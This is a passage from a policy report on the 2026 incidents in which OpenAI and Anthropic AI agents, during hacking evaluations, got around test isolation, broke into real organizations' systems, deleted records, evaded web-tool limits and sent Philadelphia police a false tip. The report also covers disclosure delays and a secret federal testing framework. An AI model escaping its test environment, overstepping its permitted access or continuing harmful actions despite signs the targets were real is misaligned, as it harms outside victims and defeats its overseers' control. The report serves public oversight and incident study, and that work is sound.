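The evidence of OpenAI's contact with Congress is stronger. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had spoken with OpenAI employees after the announcement. OpenAI's technical report lists the outsiders who helped with its response, including its lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, but its account of that response names no government body. OpenAI may still have involved the government, since companies often keep such contacts private.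 On 10 August, however, House members were still asking the company whether it had told any agency about the incident.

No federal AI rule required OpenAI to tell Kratsios anything. Biden's reporting rule was no longer in force, and Trump's June order did not ask developers to report incidents. State law doesn't seem to have filled the gap. According to Newsroom America's summary of a September MIT Technology Review article, the agent attacks had exposed gaps in state AI laws and left regulators to rely on consumer protection law and lawsuits. In any case, a state rule would normally require developers to report to state officials, not to the president's adviser. Kratsios therefore depended on OpenAI or another official choosing to inform him.

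Kratsios may not have been the most important person to inform. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls Susie Wiles, who has since left as chief of staff, the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months that appear to include July. She coordinated the departments and agencies working on AI policy. Kratsios had the technical role, but Wiles was better placed to turn a warning into a decision. There is no public record of whether she was briefed on the breach or discussed it with him.

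### What a briefing can do

An adviser who has been briefed can alert agencies that have powers or skills the adviser lacks. Kratsios could have asked the Commerce Department's center to examine GPT-5.6 Sol, or asked CISA to warn other users of the software whose flaws OpenAI's agents had exploited. He could not order either agency to act, since neither reports to his office. Without a request, though, each agency would have had to learn of the breach from the news and decide for itself whether to act. There is no public evidence that he made either request, and the official's word "monitoring" doesn't imply that he did.

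A briefing can also raise an issue while officials are still making decisions. On 23 July, officials had nine days left to finish the testing framework under the June order. Kratsios, whom they had to consult, could have proposed adding security standards for test environments or putting the subject on the agenda for an August meeting with AI companies. His office has not said that he proposed either.

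A briefing can also shape what the president says, because an adviser who knows the facts can prepare an answer before a reporter asks. Officials across the government may then treat that answer as policy. A briefing probably did not shape Trump's answer on 29 July. He gave no detail about the breach beyond what was in the reporter's question, and there is no report that Kratsios had discussed it with him. He had already made the argument about China in May, so he could have given the same answer without any briefing.

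### What a briefing cannot do

Kratsios had no power to obtain OpenAI's logs, the detailed records of what the agents did, because his office cannot demand documents from a private company. Hugging Face, the main victim, could not get the full logs either. *Trump Considers AI Controls After OpenAI Breach* (Sen, 2026) reports that Delangue met OpenAI executives and publicly called on the company to release them. As of 10 August, OpenAI had not done so. Investigators can use a subpoena or a search warrant to obtain such records, so Hugging Face's report to law enforcement offered a better route to the evidence than the White House briefing did.

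Without the logs, an adviser can't verify a company's account. OpenAI described its findings as preliminary on 21 July, and an adviser who relied on them would have had an incomplete picture:

| What OpenAI said in July | What it added later |
|---|---|
| On 21 July it named Hugging Face as the company its models had broken into | On 28 July it disclosed four accounts on other services |
| Its security team had discovered the activity internally | The alert on 19 July concerned separate activity on its own network |
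| The tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" | Agents had got around the isolation in May and taken control of an internal system in June |
| No model planned for upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face | A separate model, related to its next model, Astra, had regained administrator access to an internal system on 19 July |

There is no evidence that OpenAI deliberately misled the government. Several of these facts probably took weeks to establish, and the company published them itself. The statement about upcoming releases also seems accurate. But an official considering how to test OpenAI's next model would have wanted to know about the incident involving a related one. OpenAI says the two models had different final training, which strongly affects behavior, so the incident doesn't show that Astra would do the same, but it would still have been a good reason to ask more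 questions.

Outside experts examined the models' behavior at OpenAI's invitation. The company hired CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done. It also arranged an assessment by METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI, and said the two groups would publish the terms of their work along with their findings. Publishing the terms helps readers judge how independent the reviewers were, but it doesn't give the government access to the material they examined.

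OpenAI said little publicly on the day Reuters reported the briefing. Its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the incident at a media event, and the next day a spokesperson promised a technical report without giving a date (Fortune, 2026). On 28 July Hugging Face published a 23-page analysis. OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post, according to another Fortune article (2026). Until then, Hugging Face's customers and the public knew less about the attack than news of the White House's monitoring might have led them to assume.

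Kratsios also could not order a remedy. OpenAI decided on its own to block the ExploitGym test, restrict its research network and shut down the prototype. By 23 July staff had reported that every process using the prototype's family of models had stopped, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July, the day Trump spoke. An inspector with access to OpenAI's systems might have found that version sooner, but an adviser who only heard the company's reports could not have.

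Other parts of the government had stronger powers, but no public order restricted OpenAI after the breach. The Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic in June, reportedly over a risk of misuse, whereas OpenAI's models had caused actual harm. The government may have treated OpenAI differently because the prototype was not available to customers, OpenAI had already deactivated it, and the public version of GPT-5.6 had safeguards that the company had removed for the test. Export controls are also a poor tool for making a company secure an internal test. Nobody in the government publicly explained the difference in treatment.

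### Sam Altman's meetings in Washington

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met senators and administration officials in Washington in the week of Trump's remark. The visit followed the breach, as The News International's *OpenAI's Sam Altman to meet Trump officials after Rogue AI agent incident* (2026) reports, but OpenAI had not arranged it in response. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman to Brief White House on OpenAI Models’ Impact on Work* cites a Bloomberg report from 21 July, the day of the disclosure, that Altman was planning to brief White House officials and lawmakers the next week on upcoming models and their effects on work.

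Altman was also due in Washington on 21 July for a Federal Reserve conference. He planned to argue that AI was already making Americans more productive and to promise to make it available to as many people as possible, according to Axios' *Altman plans D.C. push to "democratize" AI economic benefits* (2026). OpenAI therefore disclosed a serious security failure while campaigning to win support for its products.

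The following week's visit also had a commercial purpose. The Next Web's *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026) said that Altman would press for quick approval of OpenAI's most powerful model. No law required this approval, but in June OpenAI had said it would limit the release of a new model at the administration's request, so it had good reason to want officials' support. The Next Web also wrote that the model Altman was presenting had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI contradicted this two days later, saying that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part.

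On 29 July, Altman met at least four senators: Ohio Republicans Bernie Moreno and Jon Husted, and Democrats Raphael Warnock and Mark Warner. He told reporters that they had discussed the hack "a little bit" but it was not the focus. He also said that OpenAI had been in "a lot of meetings about what's happening there", but did not say with whom. Two days later, the top Republican and top Democrat on the House cybersecurity subcommittee were still asking OpenAI for a briefing on the breach, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

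Less is public about Altman's talks with the administration. PYMNTS's *OpenAI, Trump Administration Discuss Voluntary AI Safety Testing* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the talks concerned voluntary safety testing, but doesn't name the officials. The talks may have included Kratsios or covered the breach, but there is no evidence of either. If Altman did brief Kratsios that week, that was separate from the briefing Reuters had reported on 23 July.

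Altman had also talked with the White House about tools to "pace" AI development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), which doesn't name its source or date the conversation. Such tools would give the government the option of slowing development later. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers had asked Washington for something similar in a petition on 28 July, and Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it. The conversation Axios reported is the closest thing in the public record to a discussion of new government controls between OpenAI and the White House that summer. But the tools were meant for future AI that might advance beyond human control, and would not have secured the test environment that had just failed.

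### Trump's argument about China

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was in the room when Trump answered the question about controls. Trump argued that controls would slow American companies down while China had almost none. He also said the United States was ahead "by a lot", that AI was bigger than the internet, and that whoever "wins with AI" was "going to win".

Trump did not mention new federal powers in his answer, and he spent more of it on the dangers of restriction than on the breach. News reports made the answer sound more definite than it was. Sen wrote that the administration was considering expanding federal authority over AI, and Sinkewicz's (2026) article was headlined *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*.

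The breach offers some support for his argument. OpenAI said that the strict controls it imposed on its research network afterward came "at the cost of research velocity". When Hugging Face staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. The commercial models' developers, not the government, had imposed the safeguards, but the case shows how badly designed controls can lead an American company to use a Chinese product.

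The argument is weaker for the failure that had occurred. A rule that developers must secure their test environments would mainly affect dangerous experiments and need not delay the release of a finished model. Poor security also slowed OpenAI down, since on 25 July it stopped all work on the prototype and the models derived from it, and it kept its hacking tests under restrictions for some time. A developer that wants to stay ahead of China has its own reasons to avoid such an interruption.

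Trump also overstated the contrast with China. Since 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public, although its rules deal largely with political content. The Commerce Department's testing center had just estimated that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about six months behind American models. Whether that lead is "a lot" depends on how long a proposed control would delay American companies. An approval process lasting half a year could use it up, but a requirement that took a few days would hardly threaten it.

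The administration kept arguing against heavy regulation after more agent attacks, including Anthropic's, came to light. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 22 September that Trump and his officials had consistently cited the fear of Chinese dominance in pushing for fewer regulations. On 1 October, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross warned against overregulation and called for closer cooperation with industry to counter China (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). Two months after Trump said he was looking at controls, his officials were still publicly expressing more concern about overregulation than about another breach.

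## Anthropic's incident disclosures and the delay in reporting them

When Trump said on 29 July that he was looking at controls, Anthropic had known for five days that its own models had also broken into other organizations' systems. It told the public on 30 July and made further disclosures on 9 September and 9 October. No federal rule set a deadline for reporting any of this, so the dates give a good idea of how much the government learns, and how late, when a developer decides what to disclose.

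### The three incidents disclosed in July

Anthropic searched for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and it described the search in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 23 July staff stopped all hacking tests and began reviewing the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July they had found three incidents. On 27 July the company informed Irregular, the testing company that had built the exercises, and tried to contact the three victims. It reached two, and neither had noticed an attack.

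In each exercise, Claude had to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Unlike OpenAI's models, Claude therefore didn't have to break out of its test environment.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems ran the program in the hour or so it was available, and the model used login details from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

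The earliest of these attacks was in April, about three months before Anthropic found out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains the delay. The company had watched some risky tests as they ran, but it generally used software to review only a sample of the records afterward. The largest gap in monitoring was in tests run by outside partners.

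The delay may have affected the government's decisions in June. Anthropic regularly runs exercises like these before it releases a model, so Mythos 5 probably carried out its attack before 12 June, when the Commerce Department restricted access to it. If so, officials discussed the model's risks with Anthropic for more than two weeks and then lifted the restrictions, without either side knowing that the model had already attacked a real company. The July search is consistent with the promise about security risks that Anthropic had made to Lutnick, although Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it.

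In the July post, Anthropic named the groups it had told, including the team that runs the software library, but did not mention any government agency. It may have informed officials privately. If it didn't, the White House learned of the attacks when the public did, on 30 July, the day after Trump's remark and two days before the June order's deadline for finishing the testing framework.

### A fourth incident and a revised explanation

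On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth attack, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The company's July search had missed a set of records from tests with internet access. Staff noticed them in August while assembling material for METR's independent investigation of the incidents, which had not yet started.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The company said it had notified everyone affected by the January attack, but gave no dates. There is no record that it notified the government.

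In its September post, Anthropic also changed its explanation for the July incidents. It had first called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay mostly in how people had set up the tests rather than in the models' tendencies. It now found that the models had been reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records, which the company had not mentioned in July.

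Experiments on Mythos 5 supported the new explanation. Researchers restarted the model from various points in its attack with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulation of a similar exercise, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about these results because a model may act differently in a simulation.

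An official who read only the July post might reasonably have concluded that developers needed better barriers around their test environments. The September findings suggested that the government should also ask how a model behaves when a barrier fails. Anthropic wrote that its wish to disclose the incidents quickly had limited its first analysis. That is a fair excuse for the early report's limits, but it means officials also need the later analysis.

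The British government learned of a related problem from its own testers. On 4 August the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice at the time, so it too was reporting on a test it had set up badly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed eleven weeks later, on 23 October. If the American testing center had made a similar finding, the public might never have heard of it because of the June instruction to stop publishing.

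### Unintended actions on government websites

The cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were less serious, but some involved websites belonging to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool.

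Anthropic described the real-world impact as "minimal" and considered the behavior much less severe than the earlier attacks. It attributed most cases to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction when it should stop. The company said it was changing its training to make this less likely.

Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The cutoff was to last until Anthropic was confident that it could monitor its agents, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, an article on a Ukrainian news site. The measures Anthropic announced in August concentrated on hacking tests and risky kinds of training. It now applied a restriction to every evaluation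 because some of the new cases came from ordinary web tasks.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

One of these ordinary tasks led to a false tip about a murder. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the Philadelphia Police Department set up to collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the form and indicated it might have information about a murder listed there, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune.

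The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to the department. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic also told them it would publish a report on Friday, 9 October.

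The exact date when Anthropic discovered the tip is not public. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that the company took more than two months to discover it. If that is right, Anthropic found the tip no earlier than 18 September and told the police at most 19 days later, so most of the delay came from not noticing the tip.

The department answered that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators" and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to the police. It also called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to the Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

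Anthropic was right that the tip did little harm, but that was because it had been marked as spam. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent more than eleven weeks following a false lead before anyone corrected it. The June order's testing scheme would probably not have helped, since filling in a web form requires no hacking ability.

### What the White House did

Anthropic said it had briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies and had notified each agency. It did not say when, or which officials it had briefed. This is still better evidence of direct contact than there is for the Kratsios briefing in July, because a named company has said publicly that it informed the White House. The statement covers only the cases in the October report, so it doesn't show whether the company had told the White House about the four hacking incidents.

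No public White House response to this briefing is on record. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), from an Indian news agency, reported that the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. The Associated Press story mentions the briefing but no directive. There is no sign that any department restricted Anthropic's models because of the incidents.

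Among the affected agencies, only the Philadelphia police are known to have commented. Anthropic withheld the organizations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so residents who use the other websites can't ask their officials what happened.

### How long each disclosure took

The dates below are all from 2026.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by Anthropic | Notice to government | Publication | Time from event to publication |
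|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attacks during hacking tests | April at the earliest | 24 July | None on record | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Attack by an early Opus 4.6 | January | August | None on record | 9 September | More than seven months |
| False tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | Reportedly after mid-September | 7 October, to the police | 9 October | 83 days |
| Other actions on websites | Not public | During a review begun in July | By 9 October, to the White House and agencies | 9 October | Unknown |

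Anthropic disclosed the July incidents six days after finding them. OpenAI published one day after it linked its models to the Hugging Face breach. In every case with a known date, the longest delay came before the company discovered the incident and could have reported it.

### Candor and control over timing

Supporters of voluntary disclosure can point out that nobody else was likely to report most of these incidents. The victims that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the attacks, and the Philadelphia police had no reason to investigate a submission marked as spam. Anthropic nevertheless searched hundreds of millions of records, publicly corrected its own explanation and released a transcript of the Mythos 5 attack, the incident that worried it most. It also gave METR wide access to other records and let employees share confidential information with METR. A company that expected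 a fine for every incident might have searched less thoroughly.

OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to search its records and disclose what it found, and Anthropic urged other developers to search theirs. But OpenAI identified its role only after Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, Anthropic might not have searched its records in July, and the attacks from January and April might still be unknown. Under voluntary disclosure, a developer also has little reason to search if its rivals don't, because a company that never looks for incidents appears safer than one that finds and publishes them.

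The Philadelphia incident is the clearest argument against letting the company decide when to report. Anthropic may have needed some of those 19 days to check what had happened, but the police, who could have been acting on false information, heard only two days before the company was due to publish. Landymore (2026), *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, emphasizes their anger at not being told for months. An agency that receives a false tip needs a warning as soon as possible, while the company has an interest in finishing its investigation and preparing its public account first.

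Anthropic also decides how to describe the severity of its own mistakes. Its assessment of the July incidents changed within six weeks, and outsiders can't check its description of the October cases without knowing which websites were involved. Withholding those names from the public is reasonable while the sites may still have flaws, but that doesn't justify withholding them from the government's testers. In September Anthropic promised clear criteria for what it reports and when. Those criteria should make its disclosures more predictable, but the company will write them itself and can change them.

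A mandatory reporting deadline that started on the day of discovery would have done little to speed up the report of the January attack, because Anthropic didn't find it until August. It could have helped in July, when a three-day limit would have meant that the government heard by the 27th, two days before Trump spoke. Officials would then have had five days instead of two to consider the incidents before their deadline for the testing framework. The notification protocol planned under the Super Intelligence Force could include such a limit. But the government will hear about an attack within days only if developers monitor their tests closely enough to notice it that soon.

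## The unpublished framework for testing frontier models

The Trump administration finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models on about 31 July 2026, ten days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and one day after Anthropic disclosed its own incidents. It has kept the text secret. Trump's June order set out what the framework had to cover, and in October the government had to list, in a lawsuit, the records it was withholding. Most of the other details come from unnamed people who attended White House meetings or heard about them afterward.

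### How officials drafted it

The June order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the framework, but Trump's advisers had already settled its main terms. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credited David Sacks with shortening the government's early access to 30 days and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. By 1 July, officials were negotiating with AI companies over benchmarks, timelines and who could use new models, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). An announcement seemed possible within a week, but the work took another month.

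Before the deadline, officials sent the companies a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on it, and Axios' *Scoop* of 9 September says that companies returned "red lines" (marked edits). Neither article describes the edits, so outsiders can't tell which provisions the companies softened or added. On 29 July, Hess wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) that the framework was nearly final, but that it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary.

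On 3 August an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline". Officials showed it to companies at the White House the next day. Some reports described it as still a draft, including SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), which cited The Information. The official was probably right, because the government's later list of withheld records includes a seven-page Word document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

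*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended the meeting. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) also lists Google and describes the visitors as executives, while Axios called it a staff-level meeting. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke at a security conference in Las Vegas the same day, so his staff probably ran much of the meeting without him.

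Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. Axios reported in September that the companies were essentially relying on memory. A developer that wanted to follow the procedure might therefore have had no copy for its lawyers to check. According to Semafor, officials said they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, though they didn't plan to release the text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret on 10 September.

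### How a model would go through it

The table separates what official documents establish from what unnamed sources have told reporters. Most of the unofficial details come from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing to obtain the framework's text, summarized them for a court in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026).

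| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A developer asks whether its model is covered, and the NSA director applies a classified threshold | June order |
| Coverage | Only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks qualify | Unnamed sources |
| Early access | The government gets the model up to 30 days before the trusted partners | June order |
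| Early access | The model stays in a high-security environment, logs record who uses it, and the company's own employees have restricted access | Unnamed sources |
| Testing | Agencies measure the model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks | June order |
| Testing | Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review | Unnamed sources |
| Trusted partners | Officials tell the developer which partners they have cleared, drawing on customer lists sent to ONCD | Government's list of withheld records |
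| Release | The developer may release the model without a license | June order |

The reported definition of a covered model differs from the order's, because "national security risks" could include dangers other than hacking. The sources said that the framework didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" either. One of them told Axios in September that officials in effect expected companies to know when they were making a new frontier model. That may be enough for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models obviously qualify, but a smaller developer could easily misjudge whether its model does.

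The restriction on employees is the most surprising detail. If it applies to most of a company's staff, it would disrupt the company's work, because AI companies use their newest models themselves. It would also partly address the concern that a developer can use a model internally long before the government sees it. But the restriction would last at most 30 days and would begin after much of the internal testing was done. If OpenAI had not submitted its research prototype, which it never planned to release, the restriction would not have covered it.

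Neither the order nor the press reports explain what happens if a model does badly in the tests. Officials could ask for stronger safeguards, a later release or a shorter list of partners. The framework can't give them the power to require these steps, but a developer would still have to consider the risk of another export control letter.

In September, companies still didn't know how to start the process or who would see their models, according to Axios. Some who attended the August meeting had already complained to Mitchell about a lack of guidance, while others thought the framework was meant to change as the technology developed. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody had a good understanding of what would put a model in the "penalty box".

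### Whether any model has gone through it

The government was reviewing models before it had a finished framework. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The review of GPT-5.6 did not prevent a version of the model from taking part in the attack on Hugging Face, which started inside OpenAI's own systems. The first recovered action dates from the day of the release. The officials may still have judged the public version correctly, since OpenAI had removed safeguards for its internal test.

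The best evidence that the framework itself is in use comes from the government's list of withheld records. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a website that follows AI lawsuits, describes 28 of them as messages telling AI labs which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. All but one of these messages are emails. The other is a Commerce Department letter, possibly the one from late June that let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again.

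The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials started clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework and were still clearing them nearly seven weeks afterward. The records also support CNBC's July report that the White House was deciding which companies could use new models.

Clearing partners is only one step. The public description of the records doesn't name any model, show that the government tested one, or include the length or results of any test. OpenAI's Astra is a likely candidate because OpenAI released it by early September and it was the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk, but no official document confirms that it went through the framework. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government applies the framework to each new frontier model, but only "on information and belief", a legal phrase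 for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

### No process for public incident reporting

On 9 September Axios reported that the framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that advanced models cause before the models are released. The Hugging Face breach was such an incident insofar as it involved an unreleased prototype. Axios cited people familiar with the final copy shown in August. A White House official who responded to Axios did not dispute their account, and said only that the administration was still working with the industry to put the framework into practice.

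The finding concerns public reporting, so the framework could still ask companies to report incidents to the government confidentially. Axios' sources did not rule that out. A confidential report would help officials respond to an attack, but other developers and possible victims would learn about the attack only if the government or the company told them.

The gap exists because the June order doesn't cover how developers run their own experiments. Even if OpenAI had in early July followed every step in the table, its agents could still have broken into Hugging Face, and the company could still have decided for itself when to tell the public. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, concluded from the leaked details that the framework didn't seem to address many core concerns about AI safety.

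### Open-weight models

Axios reported on 4 August that the framework leaves out open-weight models. A day later, Mitchell reported that officials had told companies the framework might include such models later. The accounts are compatible, and both rely on unnamed sources. Axios also reported that the framework doesn't restrict an open model after its release.

Officials apparently made this choice while drafting the framework, because the order itself bases coverage on a model's hacking ability, not on how its developer distributes it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, had staff at the August meeting. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Lutnick and Bessent the week before. Nvidia therefore had access to the people making the decision, but this doesn't show that it persuaded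 them. The administration had its own reasons to favor open models. In Las Vegas, Cairncross called open source "vital" to spreading the American vision for AI and said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open models.

The safety argument for including open-weight models is strong. A developer can withdraw a closed model or improve its safeguards after release, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards from those copies. A test before release is therefore the last chance to act on a serious danger. In a 14 August article that Protect Democracy (2026) cited in its lawsuit, technology policy scholar Mark MacCarthy called for the government's review to cover open-weight models.

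The argument for leaving open models out is mainly about China. Chinese developers are unlikely to send the NSA an unreleased model, so a voluntary review would delay only American open models and might push users toward Chinese ones. If open models stay about four months behind closed ones at hacking, as GLM-5.2 was, the government will already have seen similar abilities in closed models by the time an open model has them.

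This argument is fairly convincing for models well behind the frontier. It would not justify exempting an American open-weight model as good at hacking as the best closed ones, since nobody could withdraw it if something went wrong. Officials could cover that case by applying the same ability threshold to every American developer, which is closer to what the order describes.

### Cairncross's defense and the case against secrecy

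Cairncross defended the administration's approach at the Black Hat conference on the day of the August meeting. He said regulation would "strangle growth, development, and innovation" and would be out of date 48 hours after the government finished making it. He wanted a flexible structure for sharing information that would let companies and officials adapt quickly after a breach (CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026)).

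Cairncross had a point about speed, since the June order was less than two months old when the July disclosures revealed a kind of incident it did not address. But officials can adapt to a breach only if they know about it, and no known part of the framework requires developers to report one. His argument also concerns binding rules rather than secrecy. The administration could publish a voluntary procedure and revise it every month without turning it into regulation.

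People familiar with the August meeting told Mitchell that officials cited national security and the changing nature of the document as other reasons for not publishing the framework. The official who spoke to Axios on 3 August suggested that the text was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order makes the benchmarking process classified, but it doesn't classify the framework or require the government to publish it.

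Many critics accepted that some secrecy was necessary. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmarks but none "to hide how the program works". Twenty-eight organizations wrote to Trump on 9 September, accepting that the government might withhold some portions of the framework but asking it to disclose the standards, requirements and structure (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left.

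The letter warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could strengthen their market position and let them shape the rules in their favor. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the discussions. Secrecy could also weaken the scheme. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that hadn't seen the framework might know too little about it to volunteer for a review.

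Legion, a legal technology company that builds on AI models, told the court that it couldn't tell whether the government had reviewed those models or might suddenly suspend them (Protect Democracy (2026)). The June export controls gave it reason to worry about a suspension. California legislators also had to vote on AI standards without seeing the federal ones. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared the framework to bank regulation, in which outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation (Rocco, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*).

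Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September and narrowed its request two weeks later. On 30 October, ONCD replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Agencies often black out sensitive passages and release the rest, but ONCD said it couldn't reasonably separate any part of these records for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

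The government relied on three exemptions for the framework itself, including the one for national security. That exemption protects only information that the government has properly classified, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The government may have classified the text later, or the official may have spoken carelessly. The government also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and several legal privileges, such as the one for internal deliberations. That privilege normally protects advice given before a decision, so it is a poor fit for a finished procedure.

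Samuel Hammond, the policy analyst who had welcomed the June order, filed his own request and called final decisions like this "textbook public records". He may be right about the ordinary rules, but courts usually defer to the government on whether disclosure would harm national security. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the court documents it reviewed in early November, when the text was still secret.

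The government has a better case for withholding the names of the trusted partners than for withholding the rules officials use to choose them. A list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking tool would help anyone who wanted to steal the tool, and the names come from developers' confidential customer lists. But a company that doesn't know the rules can't tell whether officials rejected it for a security reason or to favor a competitor.

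The legal basis is also secret. The only record the government identified on it was a draft executive order dated 24 May, three days after Trump called off the first signing. The draft includes a discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal powers. Officials need little legal authority to invite a company to a voluntary test, but they need more to decide which of its customers may use a product. The draft predates the order, so it may not address how officials later made those decisions.

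### Whether the July breaches changed the framework

The framework was under way before the breaches, so they cannot be the reason it exists. Trump set its purpose and deadline on 2 June, and officials were negotiating the details with companies by 1 July. Officials could still have added something in response to the breaches, since the finished document is dated ten days after OpenAI's disclosure and one day after Anthropic's.

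The reported security measures fit well with what the June order had already told officials to do, which was to set rules on cybersecurity and insider risk for the models they received. Those rules were meant to stop people from stealing or misusing a model in the government's care. The high-security environment and access logs that Axios described could also make it harder for an agent to escape unnoticed, but that doesn't show they were a response to the breaches.

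Officials most likely finished the framework much as they had planned it, although the breaches made far more people want to read it. If they had rewritten it because of the breaches, they would most obviously have added security standards for developers' test environments and a procedure for reporting incidents. None of the leaked accounts mentions such standards, and the final copy reportedly had no process for public incident reporting.

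The text may have changed since then. Protect Democracy had asked for the text completed by 1 August, so the government might not have listed a later version. The companies that marked up the July draft and read the final copy on 4 August are best placed to know what changed, but none has publicly described the differences.

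## Calls for an independent investigation and compulsory reporting

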